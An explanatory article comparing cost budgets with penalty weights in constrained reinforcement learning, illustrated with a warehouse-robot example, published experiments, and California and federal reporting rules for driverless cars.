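# Cost budgets as safety requirements for learned systems

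## What a cost budget is and how it differs from a penalty weight

A cost budget is an upper limit on a learned system's harm or rule-breaking over a stated stretch of operation, such as "at most 0.06 collisions per shift". The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The usual alternative is a penalty weight, an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward for each violation. The weight sets how heavily each harm counts against useful work, whereas a budget sets how much harm is acceptable. The choice matters outside the laboratory because engineers, regulators and the public all care what level of safety a system must reach, and most of them will never look at its training code.

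### Two ways to write the same wish

A learned system acts according to a policy, a rule (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the system observes into an action or into probabilities over several actions. It works in episodes, which are bounded runs of a task, such as a trip, a shift or 1,000 simulator steps. A reward function gives points for progress on the task, and a separate cost function assigns a number to each unsafe step or event. For example, in the simulated robot tasks of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the default cost is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward, J_r, and expected cost, J_c, are its total reward and total cost per episode, averaged over all the episodes it might produce.

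A designer who uses a penalty weight w merges the two and trains for the highest value of

J_r − w·J_c.

The result is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single score, and any standard algorithm can work on it. A designer who uses a budget d keeps the two quantities apart and trains for the

highest J_r, subject to J_c ≤ d.

Researchers call this second problem a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, where the designer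 optimises one and limits the rest. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the CMDP as the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning.

Many papers discount future costs, so that a cost late in the episode counts for less than the same cost early on. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses discounting in its definition. A limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the number of events. A budget such as "0.06 collisions per shift" therefore has to limit the undiscounted sum of costs per episode, as Ray and colleagues did in their experiments.

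Many CMDP algorithms also use a penalty weight, but they calculate it during training. A Lagrangian method keeps a multiplier, λ, which often starts at zero. It alternates between improving the policy on the score J_r − λ·J_c, as if λ were a fixed penalty weight, and changing the multiplier to λ + α(J_c − d), where α is a step size and λ cannot fall below zero. The next policy update therefore gives cost more weight if the policy went over budget and less if it stayed under. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which α is zero, so the multiplier never changes. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. A designer using a fixed penalty sets the fine before training and accepts the resulting collision rate, whereas a designer using a budget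 sets the collision rate and lets the fine rise until the car meets it.

### A warehouse robot

As an invented example, a warehouse robot can run under three policies. Real training searches through an enormous number of policies, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Each episode is an eight-hour shift, each delivery earns one point of reward, and each collision adds one unit of cost. Under the slow policy, the robot makes 40 deliveries per shift and averages 0.02 collisions, or one every 50 shifts.

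| Policy | Deliveries per shift | Collisions per shift | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 38 | 36 |
| Medium | 52 | 0.10 | 51 | 42 | 32 |
| Fast | 60 | 0.50 | 55 | 10 | −40 |

The weight here is measured in deliveries per collision, and we can use the table to calculate the weights at which the highest-scoring policy changes. Going from medium to fast adds 8 deliveries and 0.40 collisions, or 20 deliveries per extra collision, so fast scores highest at any weight below 20. Going from slow to medium adds 12 deliveries and 0.08 collisions, or 150 deliveries per extra collision, so medium scores highest between 20 and 150, and slow scores highest above 150.

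In this example, the penalty weight works like a switch. Raising it from 30 to 140 doesn't change how the robot drives, but raising it from 149 to 151 cuts collisions by four fifths.

Now suppose the operator sets a budget of 0.06 collisions per shift. Medium and fast both exceed it. Slow stays below it, so the operator can make more deliveries by running slow on half the shifts and medium on the other half. That averages (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06 collisions and (40 + 52)/2 = 46 deliveries per shift. Other mixtures within the budget yield fewer deliveries. For instance, an operator who mixed slow with fast could run fast on only one shift in twelve, for an average of about 41.7 deliveries.

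Meeting a safety requirement with a mixture is normal in the theory, though it may look like cheating. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, but under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that sets out the main results on CMDPs, gives a two-state example.

The Lagrangian method reaches the mixture by alternating between a policy that exceeds the budget and one that stays under it. Suppose each policy's cost is known exactly and the step size is 100. At λ = 0 the fast policy scores best. Its cost is 0.44 over the budget, so λ rises to 44. The medium policy now scores best, but it is still 0.04 over, so λ rises by 4 per round until it reaches 152, where the slow policy scores best. The slow policy is 0.04 under the budget, so λ drops back to 148 and the medium policy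 scores best again. From then on the two alternate, and their average cost equals the budget of 0.06. Real training is less regular because the algorithm has only noisy estimates of cost and the policy changes gradually. Ramirez and colleagues concede that the process can oscillate badly or even diverge.

The multiplier therefore hovers around 150. Even a designer who knew this number in advance could not replace the budget with a fixed weight of 150. At exactly that weight, slow, medium and every mixture of the two score 37, so training could return any of them, including medium alone, which has 0.10 collisions per shift.

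*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a patrol task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a third location. If both regions' weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the third location as often as the rules of movement permit, which is half the time, leaving too little for the regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy is to stay in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, all policies tie. Some policy satisfies the requirements, but no choice of weights singles it out.

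As a result, the policy in use when training with a Lagrangian method stops may not meet the budget. In the warehouse, stopping at the wrong round leaves the operator with medium. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier while the system operates, so that it switches policies whenever the running record drifts from the requirement. Averaging the policies from many rounds is another remedy, though an awkward one with large neural networks.

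Some operators will not want a mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also raises this objection, noting that a policy that chooses at random is hard to explain to anyone harmed by the outcome. A warehouse could run the two speeds on a fixed schedule, but an operator who insists on one policy for every shift has to use slow and give up six deliveries. Suppose the engineers then develop a fourth policy, with 45 deliveries and 0.06 collisions. The operator would choose it under the budget but not under any penalty weight, because an even mixture of slow and medium has the same collision rate and one more delivery, so at every weight either slow or medium scores higher than the fourth policy. Ramirez and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple non-convex problem, which is roughly one whose trade-off curve bends so that a weighted sum cannot reach every point on it. Nothing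 guarantees that neural network training avoids such curves.

### What a reader learns from each number

Imagine that the operator publishes a single figure, and that a safety inspector who knows nothing about the algorithm reads it.

If the figure is "weight 100", the inspector learns that the operator trained the robot as though avoiding one collision were worth 100 deliveries. Someone who wanted to know how the operator values harm might well prefer this figure. But the inspector cannot work out a collision rate from it without the whole table above, which the operator may not have either.

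With a budget of 0.06, an inspector can expect the accident log to show an average of no more than six collisions per 100 shifts, and given enough shifts, can use the log to check that claim. The budget alone doesn't show how many deliveries are lost to safety, but the multiplier shows how deliveries would change with the budget. A multiplier of 150 means that loosening the budget by 0.01 collisions per shift would allow about 1.5 more deliveries. Economists call this multiplier the shadow price. The penalty weight and the multiplier occupy the same place in the formula, but a person chooses the weight, while the multiplier results from the budget and the task.

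The two kinds of requirement also behave differently when the task changes. Suppose that new shelving raises deliveries by half under every policy, to 60, 78 and 90, without changing the collision rates. The same weight of 25 that used to select the medium policy now selects the fast one, and collisions rise from 0.10 to 0.50 per shift. A budget of 0.06 still produces the even mixture, now with 69 deliveries, and the multiplier moves to about 225. Ramirez and colleagues explain the general pattern by units: a constraint level is in the units of the thing it limits, whereas a coefficient only expresses how much that thing matters relative to everything else in the score.

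According to the same paper, a penalty weight is still often the better tool when the designer wants to discourage something that has no meaningful threshold. A preference for smooth braking is probably one example, but a limit on collisions with people is much harder to describe as a preference.

### The choices inside a budget

A budget has a definite meaning only after someone decides what to count, which statistic to limit, and how large the limit should be.

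In the warehouse, "collision" could cover both a scraped pallet and an injured worker. Safety Gym supplies a separate cost signal for each kind of hazard, including fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving obstacles, as well as a combined signal. Ray and colleagues used the combined signal in their experiments, so a step on which the robot nudged a vase added the same cost as a step on which it touched a moving obstacle. A CMDP allows any number of budgets, so they could have given each hazard its own. The final figure alone doesn't show whether the designer combined the hazards or budgeted for them separately.

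The statistic in the example is an average over shifts, so 0.06 could describe a robot that has one collision in about one shift out of 17, or one that has ten collisions in about one shift out of 167. A designer who cares about the difference can limit the probability of a bad shift (a chance constraint) or the average cost of the worst shifts (conditional value at risk). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of stating a safety constraint. Limiting the expected total cost is one of the most popular, partly because that total has the same mathematical form as the reward and so suits Lagrangian methods. This convenience has little to do with what an inspector or an injured worker would want limited. The strictest formulations in the survey require the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability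 one.

The theory doesn't specify how large the limit should be. Ray and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter that a human selects, and Safety Gym leaves it to the system's designer. The mathematics does rule out some values. If the limit is below 0.02 collisions per shift, none of the warehouse robot's three policies qualifies, and the multiplier would grow without end. If it is 0.50 or above, the fast policy qualifies, the multiplier falls to zero, and the budget has no effect. Between those values, every budget has a solution, and the algorithm works the same way whether the budget is 0.04 or 0.4.

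## Whether a budget is easier to specify than a penalty weight

An inspector can learn more from a budget than from a penalty weight, but a budget that is easy to interpret may still be hard to choose. Researchers who favour budgets usually claim that they are also easier to choose, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they are easier to interpret.

### The case for a threshold

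The main argument comes from Ray and colleagues, who point out that a designer cannot check a penalty weight before training. In their terms, no invertible map connects the "desired safety specification" to the "correct trade-off parameter". Suppose an engineer wants at most 0.06 collisions per shift from the warehouse robot. To work out a suitable weight, she would need the table of policies, which she can only get by training. So she guesses a weight, trains the robot, counts the collisions and guesses again. The robot learns to drive dangerously if the weight is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large, because it can avoid collisions by standing still. With a budget, she only has to write down 0.06, and the Lagrangian method searches for the weight.

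Ray and colleagues also argue that a threshold suits safety requirements because a safety measure generally has a saturation point, past which lowering it further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget can mark that point, but a penalty weight can't because it rewards every unit of cost avoided equally, however few remain.

This seems right for limits like motor temperature, where cooling a motor that is already well within its rating makes no one safer. It is less convincing for collisions with people. Cutting injuries from six per 100 shifts to three prevents three injuries, and going further would prevent more. An operator who stops at six probably does so because going lower would mean fewer deliveries, in which case the budget is a compromise between safety and output.

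Their remaining complaint about weights is that a fixed weight may produce a safe policy in the end and still allow hundreds of crashes during training, which matters if the robot learns on a real warehouse floor. A budget solves this only if the algorithm also keeps the robot within the limit while it learns, and a budget on the finished policy's cost does not require that.

### Three requirements and 343 weight settings

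Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to guess penalty weights in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They did the work at the video game company Ubisoft, where designers want computer-controlled characters to behave in particular ways, so the requirements are not only about safety. A simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time.

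Roy and colleagues began with penalty weights. The character lost a fixed amount of reward for each step on which it looked away, stood in lava or had no energy. Each weight took one of seven values, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for three million steps at every combination of weights, then tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Weight settings tried | Settings that met the requirements and did the task well |
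|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement was easy to meet because looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the goal. Lava often lies in the way, so the agents tended to either cross it too often or do badly at the task.

The two successful pairs of weights were (0.10, 2.0) and (0.25, 1.0). The search covered every combination, so it must also have included (0.10, 1.0) and (0.25, 2.0), which both failed. A designer who found (0.25, 1.0) and then doubled the larger weight for extra safety would have ended up with a failure. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because each setting had only one training run and reinforcement learning results vary from run to run.

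The number of settings also grows quickly with the number of requirements. A search over five requirements at the same resolution would need 16,807 runs. Few engineers would search a full grid, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the work somewhat.

Their alternative is a budget on an indicator cost, which works like Safety Gym's default cost but can count any behaviour, safe or unsafe. J_c is then the expected number of steps with that behaviour, and dividing it by the episode's length of T steps gives a probability:

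J_c / T = P(the behaviour occurs on a randomly chosen step).

The requirement "in lava at most 1% of the time" therefore becomes J_c / T ≤ 0.01, and the designer doesn't need to convert anything. With discounting, the sum of the discount factors would replace T, but in practice Roy and colleagues average over all steps equally, so "1% of the time" keeps its ordinary meaning.

With indicator costs, the designer knows in advance that the threshold lies between 0 and 1, and can switch from forbidding a behaviour to requiring it just by swapping the ones and zeros. The same swap is riskier with rewards, because an agent that receives a bonus on every step may put off finishing the episode, and one that receives a penalty on every step may try to end it early.

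Each budget worked well on its own. Roy and colleagues then imposed five together, adding a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground. The agent satisfied all five but stopped making progress towards the goal. The researchers then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and used its multiplier to strengthen the main reward while the agent fell short. They also had to rescale the multipliers, because in a test with an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, the ordinary multiplier kept growing until training broke down. With both changes, an agent trained for ten million steps met every requirement and did the task.

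So the budgets also needed some engineering, and the comparison with weights is uneven. The budget agents in the five-requirement experiment had more than three times as much training as the weight agents, and the best of them had the extra requirement to reach the goal. Some of the 343 failed weight agents might have succeeded with longer training. But their runs, at three million steps each, took about a billion steps in total, roughly a hundred times as many as one budget run. I expect budgets would keep an advantage in a fairer test, though probably a smaller one than in the grid.

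The experiment also favored budgets, because Roy and colleagues had already written the requirements as frequencies, and a budget is the better tool for hitting a stated frequency. A warehouse operator who knows what a scraped pallet costs to replace, and cares about nothing else, could write down a penalty weight at once but would have to search for the matching budget. The grid searches show how hard it is to turn a known frequency into weights, but not how to decide on a frequency such as 90% or 99%.

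The experiment also did not involve anyone trying to specify a requirement for the first time. A later doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), describes constraints as "much more intuitive than manually weighting the reward components" and recommends them as the default. This reflects the experience of a researcher who helped to develop the method. The thesis also acknowledges that some behaviours are hard to capture with an indicator, and that training takes longer because the algorithm has to adjust the multipliers as well as the policy. Roy judges that the saved rounds of redesign make up for the extra training time.

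A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same plain-language description of a job and its dangers. One group would write budgets and the other would write weights, and researchers would compare the trained systems with what each group had said it wanted. Neither Ray and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues ran such a study, so their claims about ease of use rest on argument, training runs and their own experience. People may have trouble with both methods, since both require them to choose numbers. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask their evaluators for yes-or-no judgements, partly because earlier research found that people give less consistent feedback when they have to give numbers.

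### Where the thresholds come from

If budgets were easy to choose, researchers should be able to explain the ones they use. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. The meaning is clear, since the robot may do something unsafe on 2.5% of steps. But they give no reason for choosing 25, and they used the same limit in all 18 environments, across three kinds of robot and three tasks, whether there were few hazards or many.

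The same limit was much more demanding on the crowded courses. Ray and colleagues compared agents trained under the limit with agents trained by the same basic algorithm without one. The constrained agents achieved on average about 35% of the unconstrained return on the sparser courses and about 13% on the crowded ones. Part of this loss reflects weak algorithms rather than the limit itself, since the constrained four-legged robots hardly learned their tasks at all.

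Other researchers look at the system's behaviour before they set a limit. Roy and colleagues report that Zhang, Vuong and Ross, in a 2020 paper on constrained training, first trained agents without constraints to see the usual range of costs, then chose thresholds based on that range. This weakens the claim that a budget, unlike a weight, needs no trial run. A designer can learn from an unconstrained run which limits would change the system's behaviour, but not which limit would be safe enough.

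Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set a separate cost limit for each task and defend the practice. The limit is 5 for each of three simulated runners, which incur a cost on each step above a set speed. The limits are 20, 35 and 40 for three navigation tasks, Goal, Push and Button, in which a robot incurs a cost for each collision. They then repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. The table gives the returns of agents trained on the true costs. It omits Goal because that task's limit was already 20.

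| Task | Original limit | Return at original limit | Return at limit of 20 | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | +7% |
| Walker2d (runner) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | +1% |
| Humanoid (runner) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | +6% |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | −62% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | −71% |

Li and colleagues' figures show severe losses on Push and Button, though not the collapse to near zero that they describe. The runners instead broke the speed limit about four times as often and gained at most 7%.

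Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit is uninformative because it is too loose for easy tasks and too tight for hard ones. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because researchers want limits at which good and bad algorithms get different results. But it is a backwards way to set a safety requirement. The Button robot may have twice as many collisions as the Goal robot only because its job is harder, and a safety inspector could conclude from the same table that robots aren't ready for the Button job.

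The table doesn't support penalty weights either. At the original limits, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost would take about 40 points from a Button agent that earns 9, and about 5 points from a humanoid that earns nearly 5,900. A designer would need to know the task to choose either a limit or a weight well. A limit of 20 means 20 unsafe steps or collisions in every row, but to choose a weight she would also need to know the scale of the reward.

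### Learning the cost from people

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows what to count. Ray and colleagues raise the objection that deciding what to count may be the hardest part. A designer who uses a budget still has to write a cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe system just as a mistake in the reward can. On this view, constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function.

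They reply that designers need not write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward function from human judgements can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that a cost function will be easier to learn and to reuse, because a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a rule against hitting people applies to both. Their experiments use hand-written costs, so they don't test this.

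The reply also leaves out the threshold. Chirra and colleagues learn the cost function from feedback but assume that the designer already knows the limit, arguing that it often represents a predefined level of acceptable risk. In their method, an evaluator watches a stretch of behaviour and marks it unsafe if anything unsafe happens. A model then learns to label each step as safe or unsafe. Every step still costs 0 or 1, so a limit of 20 should mean 20 unsafe steps.

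In practice the model can overcount unsafe steps, because a harmless step that often appears in the same stretch as a dangerous one may get the unsafe label too. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback, the model only overcounts, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned count also stays within it on the true count. They report near-optimal performance in several domains. The method did worse when Li and colleagues ran it on the Goal task. The learned cost was about 90 per episode when the true cost was about 8, and the robot earned a return of 5.8, against 23.5 for an agent trained on the true costs. They attribute this to the length of the stretches that the evaluator had to judge. With an error that large, we can infer little about the number of collisions from a limit of 20 on the learned count.

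The unit disappears altogether when a model learns a cost score from comparisons. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024 for training language models, is an example. As Li and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of answers for harmlessness, and a model learns scores that predict their choices. If the two answers have scores C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

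1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂)).

If two answers' scores differ by one point, people should prefer the lower-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The scale therefore measures how predictable people's choices are, and has no fixed relation to injuries, losses or the number of bad answers. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero is, because adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. To set the zero, the method also uses labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. Zero is then the score at which the model assigns both labels equal probability.

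A designer can now require an average cost score of at most zero, but it is hard to say what that limit permits. In a preliminary experiment with a small language model, Li and colleagues measured an average cost of −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −3.03 for their own method. Another language model judged the answers and gave the two methods win rates for harmlessness of 76.5% and 82.1%. Ordinary training without a cost constraint would also meet the limit, with an average cost of −0.57, but its win rate was 60.7%. A regulator could not work out from any of these scores how many answers in a thousand would harm someone.

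An average also depends on the size of each score, while comparisons mainly teach a model the order of the scores. Suppose nine of a robot's ten shifts go well and score −1 each, and the tenth goes very badly. If one model scores the bad shift 5, the average is −0.4 and the robot passes. If another scores it 20, the average is 1.1 and the robot fails. Both models rank the shifts in the same order and label the same one unsafe.

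Li and colleagues found this kind of error in the navigation tasks, where they could check the learned cost against the true cost. Agents trained with the standard comparison model had learned costs close to zero, which was the limit on the learned cost. Their true costs were about 27 on Goal, 42 on Push and 51 on Button, above the true limits of 20, 35 and 40.

Their remedy is to push the scores of unsafe episodes further above zero, by a margin called the dead zone. On Goal, the true cost was about 28 with no margin, 18.5 with a margin of 1 and 16.5 with a margin of 2. The written requirement was an average score of at most zero in every case, so the robot's safety depended on the margin. The designer therefore still has to tune a number whose effect she can't see before training.

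Li and colleagues reduce the guesswork by adjusting the margin during training until the share of episodes that the model classifies as unsafe matches the share that the evaluator labels unsafe. But in these tasks the evaluator was a program that labelled an episode safe if its true cost was within the limit of 20, 35 or 40, so the researchers had chosen the threshold before training. A human evaluator would also have to separate safe episodes from unsafe ones, but might not be able to say what the threshold was.

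## Deciding what counts as a safety event

Suppose a Safety Gym robot drives into a hazard zone and takes 25 steps to get out. At a cost of 1 per step, it has used the whole budget of 25 that Ray and colleagues allowed per episode. If the designer counts visits to the zone instead, the same behaviour uses only 1, and the robot can make 24 more visits under the same limit.

### One log, two verdicts

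The warehouse operator has a budget of 0.06 collisions per shift, or six per 100 shifts. Suppose the robot's log for 100 shifts contains these contacts:

| What happened | Incidents | Total time steps in contact | Robot moving? | Injury? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot brushes a pallet | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Robot scrapes along a shelf | 1 | 25 | Yes | No |
| Forklift backs into the parked robot | 4 | 4 | No | No |
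| Robot clips a worker's ankle | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

If any physical contact counts as a collision, the robot had nine, or 0.09 per shift, and it fails. Counting only contact while the robot is moving lowers the total to five, or 0.05 per shift, and it passes. An operator who counts every time step in contact gets 33, mostly from one scraped shelf, and an operator who counts injuries gets one.

The operator can defend leaving out the forklift incidents because a person drove into a parked robot, but the robot may have parked in the forklift lane. Driverless cars raise the same problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County by early October 2026, and the Waymo was stationary in 82 of them. Leaving those out would cut the count by 44%. Many were probably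 the other driver's fault, but a car that stops abruptly or in an odd place can help cause another driver to hit it. Counting every crash and recording fault separately is safer, because disputes over blame then don't change the total.

Severity is harder to handle, because if a designer makes worse events cost more, the total becomes difficult to interpret. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe-learning algorithms, uses both fixed and severity-weighted costs. In one task, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which a restricted leg touches the ground. In another, the cost increases the higher the robot rises above a height limit. In every task, a policy counts as safe if its cost is below 25 per episode, so 25 is a number of steps in the first task and a sum of excess heights in the second. Weighting by severity also has the same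 problem as penalty weights, because someone has to decide how many damaged pallets are equivalent to an injured ankle. Separate budgets for injuries and damage avoid that decision.

The verdict also depends on the exposure unit, the unit of operation by which the operator divides the count. Suppose the operator adds 60 night shifts in which the robot sits on its charger and nothing happens. The rate falls from 0.09 to 9/160, or about 0.056 per shift, and the robot passes even if every contact counts. A rate per hour of movement would stay the same. A rate per mile has a similar weakness to a rate per shift, because a mile on an empty road counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time.

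Finally, the count of safety events depends on who or what records them. A bumper sensor records every touch above a certain force, while a tired supervisor may not write up a scraped pallet. Some harms end up in a different record. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes injuries that the news site TechCrunch found in US workplace-safety data. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver could not work for more than 150 days. A crash count would omit injuries from braking when the car hits nothing.

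### Counting how long a violation lasts

Counting unsafe steps partly accounts for duration, but the total doesn't show whether the steps were consecutive. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with two paths towards the centre of a circle that contains a forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one and 3 on the other. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer run more harmful than a few brief lapses.

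Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), starts with the longest unsafe run in each episode and divides it by the episode's length. For each batch of episodes, it takes the highest of these values:

MCC = max over episodes of (longest unsafe run / steps in the episode).

EMCC is the average MCC over many batches. If both example paths were 50 steps long, the maximum in Eckel and colleagues' simplest tasks, their ratios would be 0.16 and 0.06. They calculate EMCC separately for the early, middle and late parts of training to see how dangerously an algorithm explores as it learns. They also calculate an average for the worst batches alone, to focus on the longest violations.

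EMCC suits hazards that do more damage the longer they last, such as heat or toxic fumes, better than it suits collisions. A robot that hits nine people's ankles for one step each would score better than one that leans on a shelf for eight steps in an episode of the same length. EMCC also ignores every violation except the longest, so it can supplement a total but not replace it.

The choice of batch also matters, because a larger batch has more chances to include one long run, which tends to raise the maximum even if the policy is no more dangerous. In the simplest tasks, Eckel and colleagues collected ten episodes per round of training for two algorithms and one episode per round for three others. If each round counts as a batch, part of any difference between the two groups comes from the difference in batch size.

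### Disengagements in California

California's long public record of driverless car tests shows what happens when a regulator chooses a poor event to count. From 2014, the state required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when the technology fails or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate control.

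That definition depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. A driver who grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a cyclist never finds out whether the car would have corrected itself. The company could replay the moment in a simulator, conclude that the car would have avoided the cyclist, and decide that the takeover was not needed for safety. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could therefore report different numbers.

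The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 revisions describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The regulation itself was worded more narrowly, so the companies probably also differed on what counted.

The published rates varied enormously. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a repost of a 2020 article from The Verge, gives figures for 2019:

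| Company | Test miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 |

Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's, but its cars were not necessarily 140 times as dangerous. A company will have more takeovers if it tests on busy streets rather than quiet roads, or if it deliberately seeks out situations its software handles badly. It may also tell its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, which raises the rate and protects the public. All three companies dismissed the metric. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the comparison made Waymo and Cruise look good.

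Comparing a company with itself over time removes only some of these differences. In a statement calling the technology unproven, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that the robotaxi developer Nuro went from one disengagement per 2,044 miles in 2024 to one per 646 miles in 2025. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets as it prepared to launch a service with Uber. The rate alone is not enough to tell which. The California DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

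Publishing the rate also gave companies bad incentives. A company could improve its figure by making better software, but it took less effort to add easy miles, interpret the definition narrowly, or tell drivers to wait longer before intervening. Waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. The requirement also applied only to testing, so companies didn't have to report miles driven in commercial service.

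The reports still had some value as a list of problems, because an engineer can learn from the cause of a takeover even if the number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports to help identify the technology's limitations.

California ended disengagement reporting when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The department accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the replacement, which depends on the type of permit:

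| Event or quantity | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within days or monthly | Within days or monthly | Within days or monthly |
| System failures in which a person takes over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilisations (a car gets stuck in traffic) | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
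| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Collision reporting began immediately, monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an autonomous car appears to break a traffic law.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every such failure that leads a test driver to take over, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover. This makes it harder for companies to dismiss a takeover afterwards.

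But a learned driving policy can make a bad choice while every component works. For example, a test driver might take over because the car is about to turn into a closed lane. The old definition covered this, because safe operation required the driver to act. Under the new definition, someone has to decide whether the bad choice was a malfunction. That definition also includes degraded performance, so a strict reader would count the takeover, but a company could argue that a system working as designed had not failed.

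### Crash reports and human drivers

A crash is easier to define than a disengagement, but a regulator still has to decide which crashes to count. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. For automated driving, the order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if the software handed back control a moment earlier. The order applies regardless of fault, and it can cover a car that makes no contact if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.

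NHTSA amended the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. California uses the amended version for its own collision reports and, under the California DMV text, will keep using it even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

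A damage threshold can lower the number of reported crashes without preventing any. The Los Angeles Times counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025, and 186 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Waymo was adding cars throughout, and the federal definition became narrower halfway through 2025, so the trend doesn't reflect driving quality alone. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November 2026. Without each company's mileage, that share could simply mean that Waymo does most of the autonomous driving in the state.

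Dividing by miles gives a rate, but that rate is hard to compare with the rate for human drivers because of another difference in recording. Companies must report minor crashes that human drivers often settle between themselves without telling the police. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes in the Los Angeles data caused no apparent injury. Researchers therefore compare outcomes that both sets of records are more likely to contain, usually crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deploys, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death.

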